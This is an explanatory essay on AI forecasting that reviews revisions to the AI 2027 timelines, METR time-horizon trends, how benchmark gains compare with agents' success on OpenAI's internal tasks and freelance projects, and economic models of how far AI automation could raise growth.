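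The August update also added two measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. The project had relied on time horizons, but nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need. In the simplest version of the speedup forecast, Kokotajlo assumed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast, and that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months. The gain would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, which encouraged Kokotajlo, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because one person chose all the inputs.

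Within three months, METR's study of Anthropic cast doubt on the new model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted the study as showing that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, which produced the fastest forecast on the team, the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November. The team now expects AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50 percent chance that this would happen before 2029, and the others had expected it later.

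They reached the new date partly by keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure. The median arrival in those simulations was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Discarding most of a model's simulations is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if the model is basically sound, but a surprise this large is also evidence against the model. If a rival model had given the same result a 20 percent chance, the result would favor the rival by at least five to one. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

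The new forecasts also depend heavily on one report, and Anthropic redacted its most important evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He also argues that many people are only now making revisions they should have made months ago.

Kokotajlo's record gives that criticism some support. If a forecaster takes full account of each piece of evidence, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Kokotajlo pushed his forecasts back in 2025, then moved them earlier three times in 2026. Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so they are only weak evidence that he has been reacting too slowly.

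### Trend lines against judgment

The 2022 tournament provides the best direct comparison of trend lines with human judgment. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that extended the current trend or assumed no change. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but FRI found no evidence that even the median beat the trend. These results cover all 38 questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Simple rules do well on such questions, so the tournament is weaker evidence about fast-moving AI benchmarks.

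AI forecasters often did worse because they expected less progress than the trend implied. Epoch AI suspects that many people underestimated scores on Cybench because they considered how hard the benchmark was instead of extending past scores. Todd predicted a pace between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster trend continued. Todd also treated all percentage-point gains as equal, although on an S-curve a rise from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

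A forecaster who extrapolates the trend still has to choose which trend to use. The table extends a five-hour time horizon in late November 2025 to the end of 2026, using doubling times that METR estimated from different periods and task suites.

| Data behind the trend | Doubling time | Horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite, since 2019 | 207 days | 19 hours |
| Original suite, since 2023 | 165 days | 26 hours |
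| Version 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 41 hours |
| Version 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 109 hours |

Cotra's forecast of 24 hours falls between the first two rows, so it was a reasonable reading of the older data. The later rows would have been more accurate, but a forecaster who similarly favored fast progress in 2025 would have leaned toward Greenblatt's eight-hour case, which turned out to be wrong.

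A trend line's accuracy depends more on whether methods change than on how many months ahead it extends. Extending recent trends predicted most benchmarks well over 2025, but the forecast for MATH failed completely within a year. Much longer forecasts are still mostly unsettled. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra's 2020 compute-based model gave a median date of 2053 for human-level AI, and that Davidson's 2023 version moved it to 2043. Scott Alexander, who wrote the article, thinks both dates now look late, but neither has arrived.

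### Which forecasts people count

If a forecast gives a date that is still far off, the only way it can have failed so far is by predicting progress that was too slow. For example, a forecast that AI will first solve a great mathematics problem around 2054 fails if AI solves one much sooner, but a forecast that is too optimistic about what AI will do by 2054 can't be shown wrong for another 28 years. A list of long-range forecasts that have already failed will therefore consist almost entirely of forecasts that underestimated the speed of progress.

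Kokotajlo became known partly for a story he wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of what followed. Few readers go back to the stories from 2021 that turned out badly, so one success is weak evidence of how often such stories come true.

The forecasting record also depends on the subject. Most of the forecasts above concern mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and AI has improved fastest. Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that both *AI 2027* and extensions of METR's trend greatly overstate the length of the research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI.

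The Hypermind contest, the 2022 tournament and the 2025 AI Digest survey avoid much of this bias because their organizers fixed the questions and dates in advance. Forecasters in all three still underestimated AI benchmark scores more often than they overestimated them. But the errors were much smaller in the AI Digest survey, whose respondents already expected fast progress. Raising every forecast because of past underestimates could therefore easily overcorrect.

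## Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

Benchmark scores can rise faster than a model's usefulness because benchmark tasks differ from most work in ways that suit AI. Lee describes these tasks as well defined, self-contained and easy to check. In a real job, a task often depends on other tasks or other people, its goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

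METR, in a passage that Witkin quotes, lists similar differences between its tasks and real ones. A program has to score every task, which leaves little room for value judgments. The model never has to work with or compete against other agents, it seldom has to conserve a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result.

Training adds to the difference between benchmarks and real work. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can grade, which are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures, and notes that those three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted. It found no speedup on the fourth, which recent training has not focused on, but that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

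The effect of clear instructions is hard to separate from the effect of training. Agents do better on a programming benchmark called MirrorCode than on METR's own suite. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes METR's guess that either MirrorCode's precise, checkable specifications help them or companies already train on similar tasks. If the specifications are the reason, employers could get more out of today's models by writing better instructions, but if training is the reason, the gains will reach other work only as developers train for it.

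Models have also improved at tasks that a program cannot score. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes GDPval, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark with tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compared the work of models and professionals without knowing which was which. OpenAI's models went from winning about 10 percent of comparisons to about 35 percent in a year, and Claude Opus 4.1 nearly matched the professionals. The models did best when the prompt contained everything they needed, and less well in occupations that depend on relationships or on working out what a client wants.

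### Success rates inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI published data on the tasks its research staff give to coding agents. It used an AI classifier to determine whether the agent had succeeded, left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

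OpenAI's November update estimates how often agents succeeded on their own. For tasks of two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The rate also varied widely with the kind of work, as *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* sets out:

| Kind of work | Success without help |
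|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

These differences make the overall trend harder to interpret. Suppose that agents always succeed at 79 percent of monitoring tasks and 25 percent of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from a quarter of requests to half, the overall success rate rises from about 39 to 52 percent even though the agents haven't improved. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what staff delegate may explain part of the rise. The success rate could also understate how much the agents have improved, if researchers hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents.

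### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam bases the case against benchmark forecasts on data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam puts the time horizon at 80 percent success at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Google's chart is similar to OpenAI's but covers only a single period.

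Naam compares these figures with the horizons that the Epoch Capabilities Index implies. Among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five index points goes with a doubling of the 80 percent horizon, so an index score can be converted into a task length. The implied horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' internal figures. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

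Naam's figure of 16 minutes is a fair reading of the data. Fitting METR's curve for success against task length to OpenAI's two October rates gives a 50 percent horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes. This fit treats the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of the two groups.

The comparison with nine hours is weaker, because the two figures may measure human time differently. METR's task lengths come from people new to the project, whereas OpenAI's staff know their own code. Kwa and colleagues found that newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how fast its staff work, that difference alone would shrink a 33-fold gap to between about 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam accepts that the difference could be as large as tenfold, which would leave a gap of about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google.

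The nine-hour figure is also converted from an index score. The longest 80 percent horizon on the METR chart that Naam uses is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, so the conversion extrapolates beyond the models it was based on. Nobody could complete some real requests as written, whereas METR tries to choose tasks with a known solution. Naam's adjustment accounts for some of this, but its size is a matter of judgment.

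If the gap between benchmarks and real work were constant, gains in real work would follow the benchmark trend with a delay. A 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about five doublings, or 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months. Naam recognises that exponential growth soon makes up for even a 100-fold gap, so the case against the forecasts depends mainly on a second claim, that the gap is growing.

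### Is the gap widening?

Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Fitting the same curve to OpenAI's rates for March and October gives a similar picture, but only at 80 percent:

| Horizon inside OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
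| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

Over those seven months, the 50 percent horizon inside OpenAI doubled about every five months. That is fast, but slower than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, at which a horizon would have grown 3.8-fold. The 80 percent horizon hardly moved.

The two rows differ because success improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. A flatter curve implies more failures on short tasks. Agents that can sometimes do a day's work may still be unreliable at small jobs, or the failures may have little to do with length and come from problems such as vague requests.

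The 80 percent result is also very sensitive to small errors. If agents had completed 14 percent of the longer tasks in March instead of 13, the fitted 80 percent horizon for that month would be 9 minutes, and it would have nearly doubled by October. Naam had OpenAI's monthly charts, which are better evidence than four percentages, but changes in what staff delegate affect every version of the calculation.

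The growth rate matters far more than the current gap. The next table shows how long it would take to reach an 80 percent horizon of one working month (167 hours).

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Time to reach one month |
|---|---|---|
| 9 hours (benchmark trend) | 3.6 months | 1.3 years |
| 16 minutes | 3.6 months | 2.8 years |
| 16 minutes | 5 months | 3.9 years |
| 16 minutes | 19 months (fitted 80% trend) | 15 years |

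The second and third rows would delay the fastest forecasts by a few years, while the last would overturn them. Seven months of data from one company can't rule out any of the last three rows. Based on the 50 percent figures, AI is probably improving somewhat more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks. The evidence that it is barely improving at 80 percent is much weaker. OpenAI could resolve much of this by saving a sample of old requests and giving the same ones to each new model.

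### Tasks that need judgment

If models gain most where a computer can check the answer, they should do worse on tasks where it can't. METR's November 2026 update included some tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing them, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both can be true if a design can meet METR's minimum standard and still not be worth using. In that case, models are improving at this hard-to-score work but have not yet produced anything METR wants. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain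 difficult to establish, so nobody can yet calculate a doubling time to compare with the 3.6 months for checkable work.

Automatic scoring does not explain every weakness. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment with a perfectly clear goal, based on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each further 1 percent gain in speed, most of it on ideas that fail. It then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 per run to improve an already highly tuned version.

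GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The expenditure horizon, METR's term for the budget at which people and AI do equally well, was between $0 and $3,300 depending on the model. AI was the better buy only below that amount. The project's maintainer judged about 70 percent of the AI's ideas usable in principle but found many of them unoriginal. METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain, and the dollar figures are probably out of date because stronger models have come out since. People's advantage at larger budgets may last longer, because those budgets pay for a long search in which someone has to keep choosing what to try next.

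### Paid freelance projects

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 projects that clients have paid for. The projects come from experienced freelancers on Upwork, and they took a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. The AI receives the brief and all the files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

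The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects when the index came out in October 2025. About eight months later, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1 percent for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A steady trend could have produced all three scores, even though the last rise looks sudden. The odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures, grew by roughly 30 percent a month both before and after the 16.1 percent result. When the odds grow steadily, the percentage score follows an S-curve, which climbs fastest in the middle.

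This is the best evidence that benchmark gains carry over to work people pay for. Many of the projects involve design, video or architecture, where no program can grade the result and AI judges can't yet adequately replace people. The Decoder reports that an AI judge gave GPT-5.5 almost three times its true score. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but its 3D model was flawed, and an evaluator could discover this only by opening the file.

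The index still selects for work that suits AI. It leaves out projects that require physical labour, long-term evaluation or direct contact with the client, and it covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It also counts every project equally. The average project cost $633, more than three times the median, so a model could succeed on 41 percent of the projects and earn a much smaller share of the money. Partly for this reason, Scale AI tracks dollars earned separately.

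The index and OpenAI's data suggest that length is not the main obstacle. Fable 5.2 completes 41 percent of projects that typically take a professional more than a day, while OpenAI's agents complete 35 percent of internal tasks that take four to eight hours. The comparison is loose because the models differ. Missing context may matter more than length, since a freelancer's brief has to explain the job to a stranger, whereas a researcher's request often relies on unwritten knowledge shared by colleagues.

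### From finished tasks to output

An agent saves time only if briefing it and checking its work take less time than they spare. Suppose a task would take a person T minutes, the agent succeeds with probability p, and briefing and checking take c minutes. If the person has to do the whole task after a failure, the average saving is

pT − c

On a three-hour task that needs 40 minutes of briefing and checking, an agent with the March success rate of 23 percent saves about one minute on average. At October's 46 percent, it saves 43 minutes, and at 80 percent it would save 104. Usefulness can therefore rise faster than the success rate once agents pass the break-even point. But if harder checking raises the overhead to 90 minutes, an agent that succeeds 46 percent of the time still takes more time than it saves.

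Checking an agent's work can take a long time because failures are not always obvious. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Some of OpenAI's researchers told the company that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone builds on it.

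The researchers nevertheless value the agents highly. In one internal poll, according to Infobae, 27 of 28 preferred the latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. OpenAI sells these products and its staff do not pay those prices, so their usage is weak evidence of what an outside company would pay. But it does suggest that agents with a 16-minute horizon at 80 percent can still be useful, since people can step in when an agent goes wrong and choose which results to keep.

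More agent work does not lead to proportionally faster progress. Between May and October, agents' working time per OpenAI researcher grew 11-fold, to 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day. Yet OpenAI's measure of its models' capability has risen only slightly faster than Epoch AI's measure of the whole frontier. Part of the reason may be that a model released in the autumn depends on research from months earlier.

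Another part is that agents speed up only some of the steps in research. If writing code takes half of a project's time and agents make it ten times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.8 times as fast. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects computing power for experiments to remain a limit. Its pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra, but one of them said that the agent had identified key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

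According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated Anthropic staff's estimates of a 12-fold gain in productivity as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company.

Agents can also remove some coordination delays. OpenAI found that researchers were asking other teams for technical help less often. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for colleagues with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Counting completed tasks would leave out most of this benefit, because the benefit comes from people no longer having to wait for each other.

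Outside AI companies, adoption takes longer. Employers have to decide what to hand over to AI and who is responsible for mistakes, and *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record on METR's chart won't persuade them by itself. Individuals need time too. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that six months after opening an account, OpenAI's users were about 50 percent more active each day than in their first month and tried twice as many different tasks. Better models probably account for some of that increase. But if people take half a year to find new uses for a chatbot, companies that must reorganise their work will take longer, and economic statistics for 2026 will reflect the abilities of earlier models more than those of the newest ones.

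## What would it take for the economy to grow 10 or 50 percent a year?

Useful AI will raise economic output, but that alone won't make output grow faster for long. Suppose AI makes an economy 20 percent more productive over ten years. Annual growth would be about 1.8 percentage points higher during that decade and then fall back. Economists call this a level effect, whereas a growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. Ten years of 50 percent growth would multiply output by about 58, so a level effect can produce such a rate only if it is very large and arrives quickly.

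*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes three ways AI could push growth above 30 percent a year. Companies could build AI workers, so the workforce could grow as fast as investment allowed. Those workers could do research, which would make later investment more productive. And even if people kept some of the work, automating the rest quickly could cause an enormous one-time rise in output.

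### Building workers

In a standard growth model, output is proportional to K^0.35 × L^0.65, where K is capital (machines, buildings and computers) and L is the number of workers. If capital doubles and the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 27 percent. Companies can invest their profits in more capital, but this doesn't increase the number of workers, so each round of investment adds less output than the one before.

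Now suppose AI can do everything workers do. AI workers are a kind of capital, so doubling capital doubles everything that produces output, and output doubles too:

Y = AK

Here Y is yearly output and A is output per dollar of capital. If people save and invest a share s of output, and capital loses a share d of its value each year, capital grows by sAK − dK a year. Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, and therefore of output:

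g = sA − d

With s = 25 percent and d = 5 percent:

- A = 0.3 gives 7.5 − 5 = 2.5 percent growth
- A = 0.6 gives 15 − 5 = 10 percent
- A = 2.2 gives 55 − 5 = 50 percent

These rates last as long as A stays the same, but in the standard model with a fixed workforce, A falls as capital grows. If A starts at 0.3, doubling the capital cuts it to 0.19, and new investment no longer covers depreciation.

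Fast growth requires that AI workers can be built and that they are cheap. Epoch AI's GATE simulation starts with world output of $110 trillion and capital of $450 trillion, which gives A = 0.24. If AI workers added no more output per dollar than today's capital does, the formula would give growth of only about 1 percent.

### How cheap AI workers would have to be

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost from the human brain, which by one common estimate does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. They calculate that enough computing power to match it cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. In their model, growth passes 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than s^(10/7) × $150,000, ignoring depreciation. Rearranging this gives

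A = 0.3 × (150,000/c)^0.7

where c is the cost of one AI worker in dollars. The table uses the same saving and depreciation rates as before.

| Cost of one AI worker | A | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 0.3 | 2.5% |
| $56,000 | 0.6 | 10% |
| $15,000 | 1.5 | 33% |
| $8,700 | 2.2 | 50% |

The central estimate of $15,000 is therefore low enough for explosive growth, but it is very uncertain. If the brain does 10^16 operations a second, which is also plausible, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth is 2.5 percent. Cheaper chips would eventually make up the difference. Erdil and Besiroglu expect hardware prices to halve about every 2.5 years, and at that rate a tenfold fall takes about eight years. Better software could also produce a worker's output with less computation than a brain uses.

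Two other costs could matter as much. The first is the cost of robots for physical work. An industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs about $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, growth would fall from 33 to 4 percent a year. This is a pessimistic case, because many jobs need no robot and mass production would make robots cheaper.

The second is the short life of chips. GATE assumes that computing hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year, compared with 6.5 percent for other capital. If 70 percent of capital were chips, average depreciation would be about 23 percent, and growth at $15,000 per worker would fall from 33 to about 15 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu note that a 40 percent saving rate would make up for 30 percent depreciation, and that some East Asian countries have saved that much.

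### When AI also does research

So far A has stayed constant. If AI workers also do research, A rises as the economy grows, and growth accelerates.

Suppose that 1 percent more spending on research eventually raises productivity by r percent, and that 1 percent more capital, including AI workers, raises output by b percent. If investment raises both research spending and capital by 1 percent, output rises by r + b percent. When r + b is greater than 1, output grows faster than the inputs, which economists call increasing returns to scale. The larger output pays for a proportionally larger round of investment, so each round adds more than the last.

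Erdil and Besiroglu take r = 0.32 from a study of US productivity by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With that value, growth accelerates if b is greater than 0.68. If doubling all the machines and workers doubles output, b is 1, well above the threshold.

Growth can accelerate quickly. Suppose A starts at 0.6, so growth starts at 10 percent a year, and A rises by 0.32 percent for every 1 percent rise in capital, with no delay between research and its results. Capital takes about 14 years to grow tenfold, and by then growth is 26 percent a year. The next tenfold increase takes six years and brings growth to 60 percent. Five years later, the formula gives infinite output. Output can't be infinite, so something the formula leaves out must eventually stop the acceleration.

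The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that this result follows almost trivially from fragile assumptions. Growth eventually fades if b is even slightly below 1 and research adds nothing, while output accelerates towards infinity if returns are slightly above 1. The paper also predicts that r will fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough, because Bloom and colleagues found that ideas are getting harder to find. They estimated that US research productivity halves every 13 years.

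The first objection matters more for the distant future than for the next few decades. If b = 0.9, research brings no benefit, and growth starts at 50 percent a year, then by the time capital is 100 times as large, A has fallen from 2.2 to about 1.4 and the economy is still growing 30 percent a year. Diminishing returns rule out permanent explosive growth, but an economy can grow many times larger before they have much effect.

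The second objection is stronger. The value of 0.32 already allows for ideas getting harder to find, but Bloom and colleagues measured it in an economy where people do the research. Nobody knows whether it would hold for research on a far larger scale. If r fell to 0.1, b would have to exceed 0.9 for growth to accelerate. But even at r = 0, cheap AI workers could produce fast growth through investment alone.

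The foundation also doubts that increasing returns in one industry imply increasing returns for a whole economy. A pizzeria may find better ways to make pizza as it grows, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza don't necessarily help to make them. This is a good reason not to generalise from a single firm, but it is a weaker objection to the figure of 0.32, which comes from productivity across the whole US economy.

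### When some work stays human

Everything above assumes that AI can do all the work. If people must still do some of it, the amount they can do can limit total output. For example, if AI let a hospital diagnose any number of patients, the hospital could still treat only as many as its nurses could care for.

The strength of this bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, tasks complement each other, and even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. At σ = 0.5, the production function is especially simple:

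Y = 1/(average of 1/x)

where x is the amount of work that goes into each task. Suppose people first do one unit of every task, so that Y = 1. AI then supplies unlimited work on nine tenths of the tasks, and 1/x falls to zero for each of them. The average falls to 0.1, so output rises tenfold. The workers whom AI replaced now move to the remaining tenth, where each task gets ten units of work instead of one. The average falls to 0.01, and output is 100 times what it was at the start.

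This is still a one-time rise in output, so the growth rate depends on how long the rise takes. A hundredfold rise over ten years means growth of 58 percent a year. Over 20 years it means 26 percent, and over 50 years just under 10 percent. Once the rise is complete, growth depends on how quickly people get better at the tasks they still do.

When tasks are automated at a steady pace, most of the growth also comes near the end. In this example, automating the first tenth of tasks raises output by 23 percent, while going from 80 to 90 percent automated quadruples it. If each step takes five years, growth is about 4 percent a year during the first step and 32 percent during the last. A long period of modest growth is therefore weak evidence that automation will never cause a jump.

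The assumption of unlimited AI work matters a good deal, because output would rise tenfold instead of a hundredfold if AI supplied only ten units of work per task. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million AI workers, compared with a human workforce of about 3.6 billion. If that capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, it would match the human workforce in about four years and reach ten times that size in about six and a half.

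For other values of σ, let f be the share of tasks left to people. Unlimited AI work on the other tasks multiplies output by

(1/f)^(σ/(1 − σ))

if workers stay where they are, and by a further 1/f if the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. The table gives the total increase in output.

| Tasks left to people | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move |
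|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold |
| One quarter | 1.8-fold | 7.2-fold | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| One tenth | 2.7-fold | 27-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| One twentieth | 3.6-fold | 72-fold | 20-fold | 400-fold |

If people still do a tenth of tasks, output could rise less than threefold or a hundredfold, depending on which case in this table applies. Much of the disagreement between economists and AI forecasters is about which case to expect.

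### Why some economists expect small gains

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate. He expects AI to raise US GDP by less than 2 percent over ten years, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025).

Task-based estimates like this one multiply the share of the economy's costs that AI affects by the average saving. For example, if AI cut costs by 15 percent on tasks that make up 5 percent of all costs, productivity would rise by about 0.75 percent. Spread over ten years, that is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, which is also Acemoglu's upper figure for productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year.

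The method is reasonable for a technology that helps with a known set of tasks, but it can't predict a jump unless someone first assumes that AI will take over far more tasks. Acemoglu's estimate dates from 2024. AI agents can now complete far more paid freelance work than they could then, so the share of tasks is the input that most needs updating.

Jones and Tonetti show that the gains can be small even if AI is infinitely productive, because some tasks, which they call "weak links," hold back the rest. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, at 0.3. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, and unlimited free software would raise output by only about 1 percent. People's cognitive work makes up a third of GDP by their estimate, and making it unlimited and free would raise output by 18 percent.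 Spread over ten years, that would add 1.7 percentage points a year to growth.

The 18 percent figure corresponds to the top left entry in the table, where displaced workers don't move. If they all moved to other tasks and were equally good at them, the gain would be nearly 80 percent, or about 6 percent a year for a decade. The actual gain would probably be somewhere in between, because accountants can retrain as electricians or nurses, but it takes years and some never will.

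The value of σ is also disputed. Erdil and Besiroglu use a published range of 0.45 to 0.87, and GATE uses about 0.6, from the middle of a similar range. But the studies behind these ranges measure how easily capital replaces labour across the economy. Jones and Tonetti point out that this differs from substitution between tasks, because companies also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks. That makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks are. This is a good reason to think the optimists' values are too high, though it doesn't show that 0.3 is right.

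### How fast automation would have to go

Jones and Tonetti also measure how quickly machines have taken over work. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate how far companies had automated each one over the decades. By this count, the automated share in US private business rose from a third in 1950 to about four fifths in 2023. If that share had stayed at its 1950 level, 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, because machines improve much faster than people and the benefit depends on how many tasks machines perform.

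But growth stayed near 2 percent a year because the change took more than 70 years. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did, or 4.2 percent in the computer industry.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future in a model where automation also speeds up research. If automation follows the pattern of private business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If the whole economy automates as the computer industry did, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

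These results depend on rough measurements. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti warn in the March 2026 version of the paper that their numbers may change, and they seem to have changed since. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth in the fastest scenario is now 13 percent in 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, because automation could come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

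Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that little in the model is specific to AI. In the model, a new idea improves machines across all tasks, whereas real companies would concentrate research on whatever was holding them back. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and its pace of automation is based on decades when nobody could build a digital worker. These are fair objections to using the simulations as forecasts. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

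The simulations are more useful as a guide to how quickly AI must take over tasks for growth to be fast. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, AI has to take over nine tenths of today's human tasks for output to rise a hundredfold. If this takes 50 years, growth is about 10 percent a year, and AI takes over about 4.5 percent of the remaining tasks each year. The computer industry has come close to that pace. For growth of 50 percent a year, the same change has to happen in 11 years, with AI taking over about 19 percent of the remaining tasks each year, more than four times the computer industry's pace.

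Jones (2026) similarly concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only once AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one.

### If no bottleneck is permanent

Weak-link tasks slow growth only as long as people have to do them. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work, given enough computing power. It divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy, moving goods and advancing science. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or perhaps academic economics, is valuable, but growth can continue without more of it.

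In this model, AI eventually does at least part of every bottleneck task, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. If people alone did one bottleneck task, it would become more and more valuable as computing power grew and everything else became plentiful, until it was worth using computing power to automate it. After that, output grows at the same rate as computing power. People still earn wages, but their share of total income shrinks towards zero.

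Even when AI does the research, economic growth in Restrepo's model stays finite and depends on how fast computing power grows. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, but someone has to pay for it. The stock of AI chips can grow 2.5-fold a year while it is a small part of the economy. Once chips and the machines they control make up most of the world's capital, their growth depends on how much output people invest and how much output each dollar invested adds, so g = sA − d applies again.

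Restrepo's conclusion about the long run is compatible with Jones and Tonetti's slow transition, because an economy can eventually automate every bottleneck and still take decades to automate the last few. For the 2030s, the disagreement that matters is over when AI will be able to do tasks such as caring for a confused patient at night or rewiring an old building, and at what price.

### What GATE predicts

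GATE combines most of these mechanisms. Each tenfold increase in effective training compute lets AI do the same additional share of tasks, until it can do them all. The simulation then sets spending on chips, research, other capital and consumption. It leaves out AI's effect on general research, so its results could be too low.

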